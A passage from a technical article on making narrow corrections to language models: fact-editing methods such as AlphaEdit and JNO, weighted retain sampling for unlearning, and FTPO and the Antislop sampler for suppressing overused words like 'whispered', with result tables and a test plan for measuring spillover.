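Other work points to the same weaknesses. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how far the outputs for preserved keys moved over 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B. The movement kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. *BetaEdit* attributes this to the free space being only approximate. According to *EvoEdit* (2025), the term that protects earlier edits grows with their number and leaves less and less room for new ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found in *AlphaEdit+* that AlphaEdit struggles when new facts conflict with preserved ones, and they relax the constraint in such cases.

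For a single correction, the choice of preserved facts matters more than these long-run limits. A general text sample may contain few of the target's neighbors, so a developer could use CLaRE scores to find facts to add, as long as none has the same key as the target.

### Training more on nearby examples

Unlearning methods usually draw their retain examples at random. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, measured how far each retain example's hidden state lay from those of the forget set. After unlearning, the model's answers had changed more on the closer examples. They therefore draw those examples more often. With the retain examples ranked from closest to farthest, each one gets the weight

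$$w = 1 + \beta \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha N}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of retain examples, α is the share that gets extra weight, and β sets how much extra. With 1,000 examples, α = 10 percent and β = 3, the closest example has a weight of 3.97, the 50th has 2.5, and everything from the 100th onward has 1. The closest 100 make up about 22 percent of the draws instead of 10 percent.

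This sampling is one of three additions to RULE, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to refuse questions about the target. Of the other two, one rewards or penalizes individual tokens, and the other spreads probability more evenly where the forgotten answer would appear. The researchers added them one at a time in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO.

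| Version | Target knowledge left, PPO | Neighboring knowledge left, PPO | Target knowledge left, GRPO | Neighboring knowledge left, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| RULE | 30.3 | 61.4 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| + token rewards | 27.7 | 63.9 | 25.6 | 70.4 |
| + even probabilities | 24.0 | 61.6 | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| + weighted sampling | 23.7 | 67.7 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

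Weighted sampling recovered about six points of neighboring knowledge with either algorithm and hardly affected forgetting. With GRPO, though, this only offset the loss from the other two additions. Neighboring knowledge also remained 16 to 20 points below its original level. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the full method caused more forgetting than RULE, but retention was 0.4 to 3.1 points lower.

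The full method adds little computation, taking 1.43 minutes per training step compared with 1.40 for RULE. The developer measures the distances only once, which was enough because they hardly changed during training.

Chang and Lee found that retain data on the same topic barely helped, but questions of the same form did help. The two results are compatible if hidden states reflect the form of a question as well as its topic, as Yoon and colleagues' measurements suggest. Checking which examples receive the most weight would show whether the weighting mostly selects questions of the same form.

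### Planning which neighbors should change

Weighted sampling treats every retain example as something to preserve, but some neighbors of an edited fact should change with it. If an edit changes the US president from Biden to Trump, the first lady should change too, but the capital should not. Huang and colleagues' joint neighborhood optimization (JNO) separates these two kinds of facts before the edit. It uses logical rules to generate the facts that should change and takes the facts to preserve from unrelated relations.

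It then chooses new values for all the facts that should change by minimizing

$$\sum_i -\ln P(\text{new answer}_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the new answers likely. The second limits how far each value moves, more strictly if the fact's key is close to a preserved key (*d<sub>i</sub>* is the highest absolute cosine between the fact's key and any preserved key). The third pulls two values together if their keys are close (*s<sub>ij</sub>* grows as the distance between the keys shrinks), because one matrix can't easily turn similar keys into very different values. Before changing any weights, JNO checks whether the planned values produce the new answers. If the main fact or more than one neighbor fails, it cancels the edit. Otherwise it applies the change with AlphaEdit's formula.

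The table shows results for 839 RippleEdits requests on Llama 3 8B. The last three rows each leave out a different part of JNO. SAKE, an earlier method, changes hidden states instead of weights.

| Method | Edit success | Logical generalization | Two-step questions | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 55.7% | 41.4% |
| SAKE | 99.1% | 62.5% | 49.3% | 58.7% | 49.7% |
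| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| JNO without the limit on value changes | 94.8% | 70.8% | 56.3% | 56.1% | 44.6% |
| JNO without pulling values together | 95.0% | 61.2% | 47.4% | 68.3% | 59.1% |
| JNO without the check | 98.9% | 66.4% | 52.5% | 66.5% | 57.2% |

Removing the limit mainly reduced accuracy on facts that should stay the same, while removing the pull mainly reduced it on facts that should change. Because these results come from changing the method, they are better evidence that overlapping keys matter than the researchers' earlier correlations are. The check canceled 3.7 percent of the edits, which accounts for most of the drop in edit success. Even without the check, JNO beat both other methods on all four side-effect tests.

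All the methods received the same lists of neighbors, so JNO's advantage doesn't come from extra information. But the lists cover the same types of consequence as the benchmark, so the scores may overstate how well JNO handles consequences that nobody listed. The lists also contain mistakes, as a judge model rated 90 percent of the sampled neighborhoods fully valid. When the researchers replaced 30 percent of the neighbors with unrelated facts, preservation fell from 63.8 to 53.5 percent.

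Huang and colleagues also compared the models' next-token probabilities before and after editing, on prompts that 200 CounterFact edits should not have affected. The top token stayed the same for 71 percent of the prompts with AlphaEdit, 77 percent with MEMIT and 84 percent with JNO. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit had scored well above MEMIT on the standard specificity measure, 66 percent to 47 percent. The two results don't contradict each other, because the number of edits differs, but the ranking from 2,000 edits may not hold for a developer who makes only a few.

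### Training on one token at a time

To correct a model's overuse of a word, a developer can train only on the positions where the word begins. Paech and colleagues collect these positions with their Antislop sampler, which checks the text as the model generates it. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. Each time it does this, it produces a training example containing the text before the phrase, the rejected token and several plausible alternatives.

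Their training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), uses a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{accepted, rejected}} \max(|\Delta z| - \tau, 0)^2 + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{all others}} (\Delta z)^2$$

The first part of FTPO's loss pushes the logit of each accepted token above that of the rejected token until the gap reaches a margin, 2 by default. The second penalizes changes to these logits only beyond a threshold τ. The third penalizes any change in the other logits. CHES filtering discards preference pairs likely to cause damage, whereas FTPO keeps the pairs and limits how far the logits move.

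A penalty on changed probabilities would oppose even a perfect correction, because the probabilities of other names have to rise when "Elara" becomes less likely. Penalizing changes in the other logits avoids this conflict. Training then aims for the same result as the logit bias on "hot" in the soup example, which left the other logits unchanged.

Moving the hidden state alone cannot do this for a whole vocabulary, but Paech and colleagues also trained the output matrix and the last five layers. Changing a token's output row does not change other tokens' logits, though it affects that token in every context. The next table compares FTPO with DPO on gemma-3-12b. GPT-5 graded the short stories and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the long ones.

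| Method | Length of list | Listed patterns removed | Short stories | Long stories | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 88.8% |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 87.6% |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 88.9% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 84.7% |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 86.4% |

DPO did much less damage with β at 1 than at 0.1. On a list of 1,000 patterns, quality fell by less than 1 percent at the higher value, but DPO removed only 75 percent of the patterns, compared with 94 percent for FTPO. The logit penalties may not explain the whole difference, because FTPO also raises several alternatives per example, while DPO raises only one.

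Paech and colleagues tested the safeguards by changing them one at a time.

| FTPO setting | Patterns removed | Short stories | Rejected logit | Accepted logits | Other logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 85% | 67.9 | −3.9 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Margin raised to 16 | 98% | 19.6 | −7.0 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| No penalty on accepted and rejected logits | 95% | 39.7 | −8.3 | −2.9 | −3.2 |
| Strong penalty on accepted and rejected logits | 56% | 69.7 | −1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 |

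The higher margin used to remove the last 15 percent of the patterns left the model repeating single words. Training tended to cause repetition in Llama 3.3 70B, so the researchers trained only the output matrix, which removed 66 percent of the patterns.

The last column averages over all the other tokens, and an average of −0.3 could include a large drop for a few synonyms. The paper doesn't break down the changes by similarity to the suppressed word, so it doesn't show whether FTPO protects that word's closest neighbors.

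### Leaving the weights alone

The easiest correction to make is an instruction such as "Don't use the word 'tapestry'". According to Paech and colleagues, such instructions have limited effect and can backfire because they mention the word, but they didn't test this. For facts, Cohen and colleagues found that stating the new fact in the prompt carried over to its consequences better than a ROME edit did. But the statement has to be in every prompt, and the old fact remains in the weights.

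A token ban takes effect immediately but misses other spellings and related forms, and it blocks every word that starts with the banned token. With 8,000 banned patterns, gemma-3-12b's writing score fell to 28, less than half its original value.

The Antislop sampler can also run permanently. It intervenes only after the whole phrase appears, so it doesn't block other words with the same beginning. It removed all the listed patterns and slightly raised the writing score. It can also match sentence patterns, and it removed every "It's not X, it's Y" construction from Qwen3-4B's stories. However, it slowed text generation by 69 percent with 1,000 patterns and 96 percent with 8,000, though the slowdown should be far smaller with a list for a single word.

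A softer setting lets a listed word through when nothing else fits. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, the model might give "Tapestry" a probability of 99 percent and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.05 percent. At a strength of 0.2, the sampler divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.99 percent. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, below the sampler's threshold of a tenth, so the model writes "Tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 percent of the listed patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt asked for them. The sampler still compares only strings, so a ban on "whispered" does not block "whispering" or any translation.

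Some fact-editing methods store corrections in a separate memory. For each edit, GRACE saves a hidden state and a replacement value, and it uses that value when a new prompt's hidden state is close enough to the saved one. WISE edits a copy of one layer's weights and routes each prompt through either the copy or the original. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on CounterFact.

| Editor | Model | Edit success | Rewordings | Specificity |
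|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 26% | 78% |
| GRACE | Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 42% | 65% |
| WISE | Llama 3 8B | 44% | 42% | 62% |
| WISE | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 45% | 62% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 90% | 73% |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 64% | 66% |

GRACE had the highest specificity of these editors on Llama 3, but mostly because its edits failed. Its success rate of 22 percent may partly reflect how the researchers set it up or scored it, since GRACE is designed to return the stored answer for the edited prompt. Even in a better setup, no distance threshold would separate all rewordings from the questions that should keep their old answers. Questions about an edit's consequences may not trigger the stored answer at all.

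SAKE also leaves the weights unchanged, but it learns each edit from rewordings and logical implications as well as the original prompt. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it did slightly better than AlphaEdit on the consequences of edits. Much of this improvement probably comes from the extra examples, so the developer still has to work out what follows from each edit.

### A test plan for one overused word

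Suppose a developer wants a model to write "whispered" less often. Paech and colleagues found this word among the 120 most overused words in 69 percent of the 67 models they checked. The developer sets a goal, such as bringing the word down to its frequency in human fiction, and then collects test prompts that are not used in training.

| Group | Examples | Result of a narrow correction |
|---|---|---|
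| Target | ordinary story dialogue | "whispered" becomes about as common as in human fiction |
| Synonyms | murmured, muttered | unchanged, apart from filling the gap |
| Antonyms | shouted, yelled | unchanged, apart from filling the gap |
| Inflections | whisper, whispering | as decided in advance |
| Translations | flüsterte, chuchota, susurró | unchanged |
| Same first token | depends on the model's tokens | unchanged |
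| Negated uses | "Nobody spoke or even" | "whispered" stays available |
| Legitimate uses | quotations, definitions, direct requests for the word | "whispered" stays available |
| Distant controls | opened, Tuesday, invoice | unchanged |

The developer has to decide in advance how to treat an overused word's inflections, because they may be overused too. "Flickered", "flicker" and "flickering" each appeared on the lists of overused words for more than 90 percent of the models.

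When "whispered" becomes less likely, other words have to gain probability, and the test shouldn't count this as damage. A better measure is each word's share of the probability that doesn't go to the target. With *p<sub>t</sub>* for the target's probability, *p<sub>i</sub>* for another word's and a prime for values after the edit, the spillover to word *i* is

$$s_i = \ln\frac{p_i'/(1-p_t')}{p_i/(1-p_t)}$$

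In the soup example, "cold" had 73 percent of the probability that didn't go to "hot". The logit bias left this share unchanged, so the spillover was 0. Moving the hidden state cut it to 27 percent, a spillover of −1. For negated and legitimate uses, the developer checks the probability of "whispered" itself.

The developer then groups the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between each word's output row and the row for "whispered". The groups should extend well beyond obvious synonyms, which accounted for only part of the effect in Madl's experiment. The developer also groups the test prompts by how close their hidden states are to those in the training examples, because the two kinds of closeness can differ.

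The same training on a random word shows how much of the change any edit would cause. That word should start with a similar probability in a similar number of contexts, and training should lower its logit by the same amount. The developer also compares the size of the two weight changes, because a random edit that changes the weights less would make the real one look worse than it is. Ten random words give a range instead of a single comparison. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

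| Words, by closeness to "whispered" | Average change in share, up or down, after the edit to "whispered" | Same words after edits to random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Closest 10 | 40% | 3–6% |
| Next 90 | 15% | 3–5% |
| Next 900 | 5% | 3–5% |
| Random sample of the rest | 4% | 3–5% |

In this case, the changes to the closest 100 words are spillover from the edit to "whispered", while changes of 3 to 5 percent would follow any edit of this size. If the closest words had changed as much after the random edits, closeness to the target wouldn't be the cause, and protecting the target's neighbors would be less likely to help. The developer should also list the words that changed most in each group and whether each rose or fell, because a group's average change can be small even if "shouted" has nearly disappeared.

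Finally, the developer has the corrected model write a few thousand new stories and counts the overused words again. "Muttered" and "murmured" were on even more of Paech and colleagues' lists than "whispered" was. If either replaces most of the removed uses of "whispered", the correction has only exchanged one overused word for another.
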